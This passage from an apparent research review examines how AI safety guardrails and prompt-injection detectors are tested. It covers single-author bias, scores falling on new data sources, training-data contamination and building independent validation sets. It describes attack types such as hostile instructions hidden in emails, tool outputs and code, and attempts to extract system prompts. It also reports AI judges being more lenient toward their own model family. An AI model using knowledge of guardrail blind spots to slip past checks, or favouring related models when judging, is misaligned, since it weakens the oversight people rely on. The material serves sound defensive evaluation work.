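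They also trained both classifiers on the new data and tested them on a third data set. Compared with training on the original tweets, this raised F1 for the hateful class from 21% to 53% for the 2017 classifier and from 22% to 62% for the 2018 one. Most of the gain came from flagging far more tweets, both hateful and harmless, and the false positive rates rose from 4% to 58% and from 7% to 68%. Flagging every tweet in that test set would have given an F1 of 59%. Macro F1, which also counts the harmless class, improved by only 4 and 7 points. Because they introduced the cap and the extra tweets together, the effect of the cap alone is unknown.

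Both classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which BERT and its variants had overtaken by the time of Yin and Zubiaga's review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021). A current guardrail has learned far more about language before it is trained to classify, so it might depend less on a few users' habits, but the 2019 results can't show whether it does.

### Language models as authors

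Most recent work on authorship concerns language models, which now write many test sets.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each recreate part of SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs like MNLI's, then trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair. Without the first sentence there is no proper way to tell whether the second follows from it, yet the classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that earlier classifiers of this kind reached about 67% on the human-written original. Because the classifiers were different, the gap is only rough evidence that the machine-written sentences contained more clues to the answer.

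Different language models also seem to leave some of the same clues to the correct label in the examples they write. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers trained on one model's data, and given only the second sentence of each pair, did much better on other models' data than on the human-written SNLI dataset. One shared clue was the capitalised word "There": second sentences containing it tended to follow logically from the first. A developer may therefore gain less variety by adding a second language model to a test set than by adding a second person.

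Those generators are old, but developers of current guardrails still worry about the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, warns that machine-written prompts tend to be too explicit and too grammatical, so a classifier learns to spot generated text instead of violations. Its developers had the generating model imitate the style of real prompts, and wrote harmful and harmless prompts in matching pairs so that style could not reveal the label. They also asked for shorter prompts than they wanted, because the model tended to exceed the requested length.

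#### Do models score higher on tests they wrote?

In *Silencer* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues had seven language models write tests and then take them. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, and compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written test. The models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that matched the group's average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above the group's average on its own test.

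To find out why, Yuan and colleagues varied one ingredient at a time:

- To measure the effect of style, each model rephrased the human-written questions.
- To measure the effect of the choice of questions, another model, o3-mini, rephrased and answered each model's own questions, standing in for a human.
- To measure the effect of the labels, each model wrote the answer key to the human-written questions.

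In mathematics, the answer key accounted for 67% of the total bias, the choice of questions for 18% and style for 15%. In language understanding, the shares were 80%, 11% and 9%. The answer key had the largest share because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If the same holds for safety tests, a developer who lets a model write the scenarios can avoid most of the bias by having someone else label them.

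Combining tests written by several models also reduced bias. With the total number of items fixed, going from three authors to seven cut the average bias from 0.031 to 0.008. Going from 50 items per subtask to 200 left it at 0.021. In the engineer's case, too, adding authors helped, while adding scenarios barely helped.

The advantage a model has on texts it wrote may be small in English. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for one another to translate, then ranked all three on each model's texts. When the texts were in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others', even when an independent program scored the translations. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage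 was 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model came first on its own texts.

With English texts and independent scoring, the gap was less than 0.1 places and did not always favour the author. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to repetitive writing in languages the models know poorly. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias. This evidence suggests that bias is a greater concern for a machine-written test set in Aymara than for one in English.

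#### Do related judges give better marks?

A guardrail labels text instead of translating it, so studies of language models as judges are a closer comparison. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge seven models' responses to 500 machine-written prompts about risks to children. After adjustment for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were, the odds that a judge called a response unacceptable were about 30% lower if the response came from the judge's own model family. Where an unrelated judge would object to 50% of responses, a related one would object to about 41%. The ranking of the seven models hardly changed.

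This kind of leniency would lower a response guardrail's recall on harmful text from a related model. The family effect could therefore make the guardrail look worse on a test set of such text, unless a related model also labeled the text and made the same mistakes.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *CoEval* (2026), dropping judges from the same vendor as the tested model did not change the results. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports no sign of favouritism in judgments of mental-health conversations, but its test is weak because it checked whether a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed more often about responses from OpenAI's models. If only the GPT judge favoured those models, the two judges would probably agree less often.

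#### Guardrails on human and machine writing

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring an author effect for guardrails. They ran three unnamed guard models on self-harm queries from an existing human-written set and two machine-written sets. A language model wrote one of the machine-written sets from a single general prompt and the other from detailed instructions that specified a topic, a country and a type of user. Rashid and colleagues treat all the queries as harmful, so the share that each guard flagged is its recall.

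| | Human-written | Model, general prompt | Model, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 70% | 64% | 27% |
| Guard B | 86% | 89% | 44% |
| Guard C | 60% | 98% | 53% |

Guard C did far better on the general machine-written set than on the human-written one, but the other two guards did about equally well on both. Every guard's scores on the two machine-written sets differ by at least 37 points. The instructions given to a model can evidently matter as much as whether the writer is a model or a person.

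None of these gaps can be attributed to authorship alone, because the sets also differ in content. The detailed instructions asked for queries from the viewpoint of groups such as researchers and healthcare professionals. Some of those queries may be legitimate, so a guard that let them through may have been right.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied who writes the test scenarios for a modern guardrail while holding the policy and topics fixed, so the size of the author effect is unknown. The experiment would not be hard to run.

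The study would start with one written policy and 20 topics. Twenty people who had no part in building the guardrails, along with several language models, would each write five harmful and five harmless scenarios per topic. Other people would use the policy to label all the scenarios without knowing who wrote them. Each author would have about 100 harmful and 100 harmless scenarios, on the same topics as every other author's.

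Running several off-the-shelf guardrails on the full set would give an estimate of τ. With a recall of 90% and 100 harmful scenarios per author, chance alone would make recall vary between authors by about 3 percentage points, so a τ of 5 or 10 points should be detectable. Ignoring that chance variation, the standard error of the estimate would be about 16% of τ with twenty authors, compared with 35% with five.

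The same data could show whether guardrails perform differently on scenarios by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed design to look for family preference among judges, which here would mean running every guardrail on every author's scenarios. A regression like Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' could then separate the possible causes:

$$\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(\text{flag}) = \alpha_g + \beta_a + \gamma F_{ga}.$$

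Here $\alpha_g$ is how readily guardrail $g$ flags anything, $\beta_a$ is how readily guardrails in general flag author $a$'s scenarios, and $F_{ga}$ is 1 if the guardrail and author come from the same model family and 0 otherwise. The family effect, $\gamma$, needs separate estimates for harmful and harmless scenarios, because a guardrail that flags more of both has higher recall but also more false positives.

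A third comparison would measure how much a classifier benefits from training on scenarios by the author it is tested on. For each author, the researchers would train one classifier only on other people's scenarios. They would train a second on the same set, but replace some of those scenarios with a third of the author's own, keeping the total the same. They would then test both classifiers on the author's remaining scenarios. Because both face the same test items, any difference in recall or false positives would come from familiarity with the author, not from the difficulty of the items.

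Finally, the authors could rewrite one another's scenarios in their own words without changing the request, and the labellers could check that the labels are still correct. If a guardrail's recall on an author's scenarios moves towards the average after rewriting, the author's style caused the difference. If recall doesn't change, the cause is more likely to be the author's choice of requests.

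## How far do guardrail scores fall on data from another source?

Existing studies of guardrails usually change the whole source of a test, not just its author, which brings new writers, subjects, formats and labellers all at once. Scores can then fall by more than 50 percentage points. Suppose the bank engineer's classifier does much worse on another bank's scenarios than on her own. There are at least four possible reasons:

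- Style: the other bank's writers make the same requests in different words or formats.
- New kinds of harm: they thought of frauds that her training data did not cover.
- Harder items: their scenarios would trip up any classifier, even one trained on similar scenarios.
- A different labelling policy: the other bank defines fraud differently, so its labels disagree with hers.

More varied training data could fix the first problem, and new categories could fix the second. She would learn little from harder items about how well her classifier generalises. The classifier may have made no mistake under a different policy.

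### Leaving out one data set at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures the fall directly:

1. Collect labelled data sets from several sources.
2. Set one aside and train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test the classifier on the data set that was left out.
4. Repeat until every data set has had a turn as the test set.

Researchers compare leave-one-dataset-out results with those from ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the items together, splits them into (say) five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Cross-validation nearly always trains the classifier on other items from the same source as the test item, which leave-one-dataset-out testing never does.

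*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the method to 18 public data sets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The malicious items include plainly harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and hostile instructions hidden in documents. The harmless ones include ordinary prompts and business emails. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models and merged two closely related data sets, which left 17 rounds of testing.

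| AUC | Cross-validation | Data set left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The Qwen probes are clearly worse than the other two on unfamiliar sources, although all four look equally good, and nearly perfect, in cross-validation.

AUC requires both harmful and harmless items, but most of the data sets contain only one kind, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds before calculating it. Pooling may widen the gap because it ranks scores from 17 different classifiers against one another, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in each. The best threshold for a single data set ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so an operator who picked a threshold on one source could get very different error rates on another, even if the classifier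 ranked the items well.

Measuring accuracy on each data set separately avoids the pooling problem. For six data sets, Fomin compared the Llama probe's accuracy with and without data from the same source in training. Leaving the source out lowered accuracy by between 1.2 points (97.9% to 96.7%) and 25.4 points (94.5% to 69.1%). Hard items can't explain most of these drops, because accuracy was above 94% on five of the six data sets when the source was included.

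### When the source gives away the label

Six of the data sets in Fomin's tests contain only malicious items and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these items correctly by recognising their source. For example, it might learn to label anything resembling an email from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose messages became a public data set, as harmless. That shortcut would raise its cross-validation score without making it better at detecting attacks.

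Fomin trained another probe to name the data set that an item came from. Using a processed version of Llama's activations, it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. On the raw activations, which produced the AUCs above, it was right 89.1% of the time. This does not prove that the harm classifiers relied on the source. Fomin found 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular data sets, and removing them hardly changed the results. The paper therefore does not claim that reliance on such features causes the gap.

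The gap also remains when the source alone doesn't reveal the label. It averaged 12.5 points on five data sets that contain both malicious and harmless items. This figure excludes BIPIA, a collection of hostile instructions placed in emails, tables and code, because 95% of its items are malicious. A classifier can still learn from a mixed data set how that source's writers phrase attacks, or what its labellers count as malicious.

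Fomin tried seven standard remedies, which changed the results on left-out data sets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Several gave more weight to small data sets or balanced the categories. Another trained the classifier with a penalty for retaining information about the source. The most informative remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the source. Recall then rose by 21 points on one malicious data set and fell by 34 on another, and overall accuracy dropped. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a source therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the source information without affecting attack detection.

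Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data to see how much new kinds of harm matter. For plainly harmful requests, accuracy was 71% with one data set left out and 45% with the whole category left out. For the other two categories, the same change lowered accuracy by about one point. Training on other data sets of the same kind had apparently helped very little there, which suggests that a new source is a problem even when the kind of attack is familiar.

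*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested the reverse case, in which the attacks were new but the harmless prompts came from the same pool as those used in training. It left one family of attacks out of training at a time, and the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families aim to extract a system's hidden instructions. A classifier could do well on this test by recognising the pool of harmless prompts and flagging everything else.

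None of these experiments isolates the effect of labelling policy. The data sets in Fomin's collection differ in what they count as malicious, and one includes prompts that push a model towards political bias, so some of the gap may come from disagreement about labels.

### New prompts for finished guardrails

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the classifier, which buyers of a finished guardrail usually can't do. But they can compare its accuracy on new prompts with its accuracy on public ones, which the developer may have used in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten guardrails with 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell least, from 56.2%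 to 49.7%.

Those figures combine harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are, so a guardrail that rarely flags anything will lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the published totals imply that its recall only fell from about 22% to about 19%, assuming it passed all ten harmless new prompts.

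The same calculation gives Qwen3Guard a recall of about 91% on public prompts and 30% on new ones, so its fall is real. Granite Guardian was stable, but its recall was only about 50% on both sets, and it misclassified a third of the harmless prompts.

The paper names Young as its only author and attributes the 145 new prompts to "the study authors", so one person may have written them all, and this comparison may not avoid the single-author problem. Young's margin of error of about ±8 points allows for the small number of prompts but not for the choice of author. Qwen3Guard's fall is larger than even the bank engineer's margin of ±20 points, so the choice of author would not explain it if Young were a typical author. But Young may not be typical, because most of the new prompts place a request in a plausible professional or personal context to make it hard to detect, and Young acknowledges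 a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed.

Some labels are also debatable. One prompt in the attack categories asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. In another, a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died. A guardrail that allows either prompt may be following its own policy correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their labels may still conflict with the policies of the guardrails' developers.

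Young's comparison can't tell any of the four explanations apart, or show whether the guardrails had trained on the public prompts, as Young suspects. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a design that would help test the difficulty explanation. It has two outside test sets, one with harmless prompts deliberately worded like attacks and one without. If false positives rose only on the first, the difficult wording would be a likelier cause than the change of source.

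### A self-harm detector outside Reddit

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) describe a self-harm detector they developed at IBM. They trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, using SuicideWatch for harmful examples and a forum for teenagers for harmless ones. On held-out posts from the same forums, the detector had a recall of 96.0% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. Recall fell to 36.0% on 20,000 prompts and responses from internal logs of people using language models.

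Accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.4% because hardly any of the log items concerned self-harm (the published rates imply 89 of the 20,000). The low prevalence also explains why precision fell from 98% to 30%. Even with its original recall and false positive rate, the detector would have had a precision of about 20% on the logs. Its false positive rate improved to 0.4%, but its recall got worse.

To test whether wording was responsible, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate barely changed. The paraphrases kept the original posts' labels and subjects, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of style. However, paraphrasing sometimes removed content. In one published example, the paraphrase left out the writer's statement that they felt alone.

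In a second experiment, Zhang and Ren replaced the harmless posts from the teenagers' forum with harmless log items that the first detector had wrongly flagged. Recall on the logs rose to 95.5%, even though the harmful training examples still came from Reddit. The new training data added no harmful examples, so new kinds of self-harm, difficult items and disagreements about labels can't explain most of the original failure. The first detector had probably learned to tell one forum from another, which is the single-class problem with only two sources. The retrained detector's precision was 75%, but this may not hold for other products because the new harmless examples came from the same logs as the test.

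### Longer inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on separate examples of both and on very long prompts, made by adding large amounts of ordinary code to short harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful items that each classifier missed.

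| | Short | Long | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole input, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code can barely affect the result. The redesigned probe averages over ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and uses the highest average. This removed nearly all of the fall in performance without any long training examples. Adding long examples also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

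The long prompts used different harmful requests from the short ones, but of the same kind, so length is by far the most likely reason the attention probe's miss rate rose by 78 points. A more varied set of short prompts would not have revealed the problem, no matter how many people wrote it.

The multi-turn results are harder to interpret because the conversations differ from the short prompts in style, difficulty and kind of request. Kramár and colleagues generated the conversations synthetically, with harmful intent that emerges only over several turns, whereas experts curated the short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no special training on either set, yet it also missed more of the multi-turn attacks, so the conversations may simply be harder to classify.

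### Changing the subject or the format

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) varied the subject matter and format of the test items separately. They trained detectors for prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a language model reads). On held-out items from the training sources, their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless items.

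The change-of-subject test used medical, legal, financial and programming texts. On programming texts, a smaller detector based on DistilBERT caught only 44% of the attacks and flagged 3% of the harmless texts. On legal texts it caught 99% of the attacks but also flagged about 25% of the harmless texts, although this rate varied widely between training runs. An average over the four subjects hides both problems. The recall figures are also limited because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks from a fixed prompt, which makes the harmful half of this set close to single-author.

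Shire and Kim tested a change of format by altering 333 harmless prompts in three ways each, for example by putting them inside a structured data record. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of the altered prompts. The original prompts came from a set about security topics, and the detector already flagged 38% of that set, so the right baseline is 38% rather than 1.2%. The new formats therefore added roughly 43 points. New kinds of harm can't explain the increase, because the requests themselves were the same. A different labelling policy is also unlikely to explain it, although nobody independently checked that every altered prompt was still harmless.

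The set about security topics also allowed a direct test of self-written data. Of its 1,472 harmless prompts, 600 were written for the benchmark and 872 came from public collections of prompts and conversations. Shire and Kim took 419 harmless examples that resembled the prompts written for the benchmark, added them to the training data, and measured the DeBERTa detector's false positive rate again.

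| False positive rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

If Shire and Kim had tested only on the benchmark's own prompts, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference to results on the public prompts either. They did not try adding examples that resembled the public prompts.

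Phrasing explains part of the 31%. Among the public prompts, the detector flagged 59% of those containing commands or role-play instructions and 25% of the rest. The collection a prompt came from had a smaller effect, which remained after Shire and Kim allowed for this difference in phrasing. Labelling errors can't explain the 31%, because a second annotator, who did not know the original labels, agreed with the first about whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases.

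### Test items that were in the training data

A large fall can also mean that the first score was too high. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 publicly released prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo, setting each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark so that it flagged 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, so its BIPIA score does not measure performance on new data.

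Training on the text of an attack did not help PIGuard when the surrounding text was different. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, InjecAgent, as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside records from a simulated customer-service system. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

Detectors' ranks on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01. The correlation between AgentDojo and the customer-service test, which both consist of software tool outputs, was 0.28 for recall and 0.67 for false positive rates. A buyer who tests a guardrail on one agent system may therefore learn more about its false alarms on another than about the attacks it will miss there.

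Liu created the labels by inserting attacks into otherwise clean records, so a different labelling policy probably doesn't explain these differences. New kinds of harm are harder to rule out, because the attacks in AgentDojo are all meant to make an agent take some action, while some in BIPIA are meant only to change how a model answers a question.

One detector, Horizon-Labs, did well on two new sources, catching 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 100% of those in the customer-service test. Its developers had trained it on inputs that resemble the outputs of software tools, and its training data had no detected overlap with any of the benchmarks. On BIPIA, where the attacks sit in emails, tables and code, it caught 38%.

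## What makes a validation set independent, and how is one built?

Test data from a new source can still depend on the developer, or on a single person. The ten guardrails that Young tested came from seven organisations, but one person may have written all 145 of the new prompts. A test set can be independent in at least six respects:

- Authors: people who had no part in building the classifier wrote the items.
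- Policy: someone other than the developer decided what counts as harmful.
- Labels: other people applied the policy to each item.
- Sample: someone else chose which items to include.
- Custody: the developer could not see the items before the test.
- Interest: the people who ran the test gain nothing from a high score.

An external validation set is written, sampled and labelled by people who did not build the classifier or its development data. The developer may still have set the policy, seen the items in advance or paid for the test.

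Many validation sets are independent in only some respects. Outsiders wrote the production messages in the test sets for *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, but the developers chose the sample. Before drawing the test sets, the developers set aside the examples that seeded their training data, so no message appears in both, though different messages from the same user could.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guardrail for Russian and English, has the opposite weakness. Its English test set is Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA published, so the guardrail's developers neither wrote nor chose the items. But no independent party held the set. The developers list it as a development set, which means they could check its results while they were still changing the guardrail.

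### AgentTrust's two benchmarks

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, before the agent carries them out. The guardrail relies mainly on 170 hand-written rules and can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. Yang tested it on an internal set of 300 scenarios and on another 630 that the paper calls "independent".

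| | 300 internal scenarios | 630 "independent" scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | No outside author named | No outside author named |
| Policy | Yang's four-step rubric | No outside policy named |
| Labels | Yang alone | No outside labeller named |
| Sample | Six risk categories, 50 scenarios each | Topics that the first set leaves out |
| Custody | Yang used them to develop the rules | Yang added rules after seeing misses |
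| Interest | Yang built the guardrail | Yang built the guardrail |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 96.7% |

The 630 scenarios were created after Yang froze a version of the rules, which is an improvement on the first set. But when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The 96.7% therefore includes scenarios that AgentTrust got wrong until Yang added rules for them. Yang discloses this and does not present the figure as a result on unseen data. The accuracy of the frozen rules on their first run would have been more informative.

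Even the 96.7% is uncertain, because AgentTrust scores 95.4% on the same 630 scenarios in Yang's comparison with other guardrails. The published breakdown by verdict (about 99% for safe actions, 96% for moderate risks and 93% for dangerous ones) averages 95.3%, which fits the lower figure. A similar score on both sets also doesn't show that the rules generalise, because the second set may be slightly easier. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that Yang prompted to judge the same actions, scored 82.3% on the first set and 85.1% on the second.

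The second set revealed the effect of the AgentTrust component that decodes disguised commands. Switching it off made no difference on the 300 scenarios, but on the 630 it raised the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust missed from 6.4% to 15.7%. Another component, which looks for dangerous sequences of actions, had no effect on either set because every scenario in both consists of a single action. Comparing the two sets could not have revealed that neither tests sequences.

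### What outside testers found in medicine

No published study appears to have measured how much a guardrail's score drops when outsiders test it. Medicine has more experience with outside testing. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

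Some of that gap comes from how the two teams labeled sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the outside team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and miss what matters to patients. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

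Outside tests do not always produce lower scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 at the three sites where Epic had tested it. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so outsiders ran the test, but not on a population new to the model.

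Reviews of other medical models also find that scores usually fall, by widely varying amounts. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* covers 101 models, 81 of which had not been tested on outside patients. In the outside tests that were done, the c statistic (a measure like AUC) fell by a median of 0.029, with changes ranging from a rise of 0.044 to a fall of 0.290. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* lists seven studies with both internal and external AUCs. The external AUC was equal or lower in five, higher in one and mixed in the last, where it fell from 0.720 to 0.577 in one group of patients and rose to 0.798 in another.

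These reviews mostly measure the effect of new patients, not of new testers. In the gastric cancer review, 22 of the 32 external tests appeared in the same study that introduced the model, so the developers had usually run them. The Epic case comes closer to showing the effect of testers who have no stake in the product, but the definition of sepsis changed too.

### DNA software tested by its makers

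US prosecutors use software to decide whether a defendant's DNA is likely to be part of a mixed sample from a crime scene. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) examined who had tested one such program, TrueAllele. The chief executive of its maker co-authored seven of the eight validation studies, and the eighth acknowledges guidance from him and two employees. The tests therefore lacked independence of interest, though this does not show that the results were wrong, or by how much.

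Abebe and colleagues also argue that independent testers would not be enough. Whoever designs a study has to choose the DNA samples, and those may be simpler than the sample in a particular trial. A program could be right about 99% of mixtures and always wrong about the kind in the defendant's case. They propose that the defence should choose a family $F$ of test populations that resemble the case, and that the software $A$ should pass only if

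$$\text{check}(A, Q) = \text{Pass} \quad \text{for every } Q \in F.$$

If a population has too few examples for a reliable result, the software fails on it.

The same rule would suit a guardrail. A hospital considering one could name the languages and departments it cares about and require acceptable recall and false positive rates in each, so that a high average could not hide a failure in one of them. The hospital also has good reason to look for failures, since it will have to deal with the consequences.

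### Building an external set

Suppose the bank wants an external set for its engineer's fraud classifier. It could proceed as follows:

1. Someone other than the engineer writes the policy, including rulings on borderline cases, and the bank fixes the text before anyone writes a scenario.
2. The bank recruits at least ten authors. They study the policy but learn nothing about the classifier, its training data or its past mistakes.
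3. Every author writes harmful and harmless scenarios in matched pairs, on the same topic and in a similar style.
4. Two other people label every scenario under the policy. They do not see the author's intended label, the classifier's verdict or each other's labels. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Software removes near-duplicates within the set, and any scenario that nearly duplicates the classifier's development data.
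6. The engineer fixes the version of the classifier, its threshold and the rule for what counts as a flag.
7. Someone else runs the classifier over the set once and keeps every verdict.
8. The bank reports recall and the false positive rate for each author as well as overall.

The scenario authors should not know the classifier because they might otherwise aim at its known weaknesses, as Grynets and colleagues did with their list of patterns. The set should have many authors because, according to the variance formula, adding authors reduces the uncertainty far more than adding scenarios does.

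#### Matched pairs

Matching is meant to remove giveaways in wording, length and format. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited the test set for their own guardrail and found an extreme case. Two thirds of its 5,000 items were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers contained only harmful texts, and the fifth contained only harmless ones. A rule based only on the wrapper caught 72.8% of the harmful items with no false positives, while the team's own 93 patterns caught 61.1%.

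Most texts appeared both with and without a wrapper, so the team could measure the wrapper's effect. Adding a wrapper raised the guardrail's flag rate from 86.0% to 98.0% on harmful texts and lowered it from 21.2% to 3.2% on harmless ones. The team recommends using neutral wrappers equally often with harmful and harmless texts, and publishing the score of a rule that classifies texts by the wrapper alone. The bank could run a similar check by testing how well length or opening words predict the labels.

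#### Agreement between labellers

The raw percentage of items on which two labellers agree can mislead, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people agree on 90% of items. If each calls half the items harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only 5% harmful, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero, so 90% agreement is no better than guessing.

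Language models can label many more items than people can, but a majority vote hides how close the vote was. *SingGuard-NSFA* accepts a label if at least four of seven models support it. Unless a model abstains, one side of a yes-or-no vote always has at least four votes, so a four-to-three split counts as much as a unanimous vote. Items on which the labellers disagreed should stay in the bank and be scored separately, since they are the ambiguous cases that single-author sets tend to lack.

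Labels also need checking after the test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took theirs from the original data sets without an independent check. When they read eight randomly chosen apparent false positives, one was a plainly harmful request with the wrong label, and another raised a question that the labels did not cover.

#### Duplicates

*SingGuard-NSFA* used MinHash to remove test items that nearly duplicated a training item. MinHash gives each text a short numerical fingerprint so that software can quickly find pairs with much of the same wording. It misses texts that share a style but use different words, so an independent validation set still needs new authors.

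It can also miss a copy inside a longer text. In the set that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, 27% of the items were surplus copies, but removing them changed no score by as much as one point. Also removing the copies inside longer texts cut recall from 94.8% to 85.8% and raised the false positive rate from 11.7% to 21.1%.

Overlap with development data can be just as hard to see in an overall score. The guardrail compares each text with a stored reference set, and 73% of the distinct reference texts also appeared in the test set. Most of the shared items were texts without a wrapper, the hardest kind, so deleting them slightly improved the scores even though the overlap appears to have helped the guardrail. Among harmful texts without a wrapper, it caught 92.4% of those in its reference set and 83.2% of the rest.

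#### Fixed settings and one run

The best threshold can vary between hospitals as much as it did between Fomin's data sets. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues calculated the score at which each health system would catch 60% of its cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 14 in one system and 37 in another, although the AUC was at least 0.82 in all four. If testers choose the best threshold after seeing the results, an external test hides this problem from a buyer who will have to choose one in advance.

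The engineer also has to decide in advance what counts as a flag. The guardrail that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, counting referrals as flags gives a recall of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 11.7%, while counting only blocks gives 0.8% and 1.5%. A reader can't tell from either pair that the guardrail referred 68.5% of all requests to a person. The guardrail also treated some identical texts differently depending on whether they were among the first 48 requests, so a tester should restart such a system before the run and record the order of the items.

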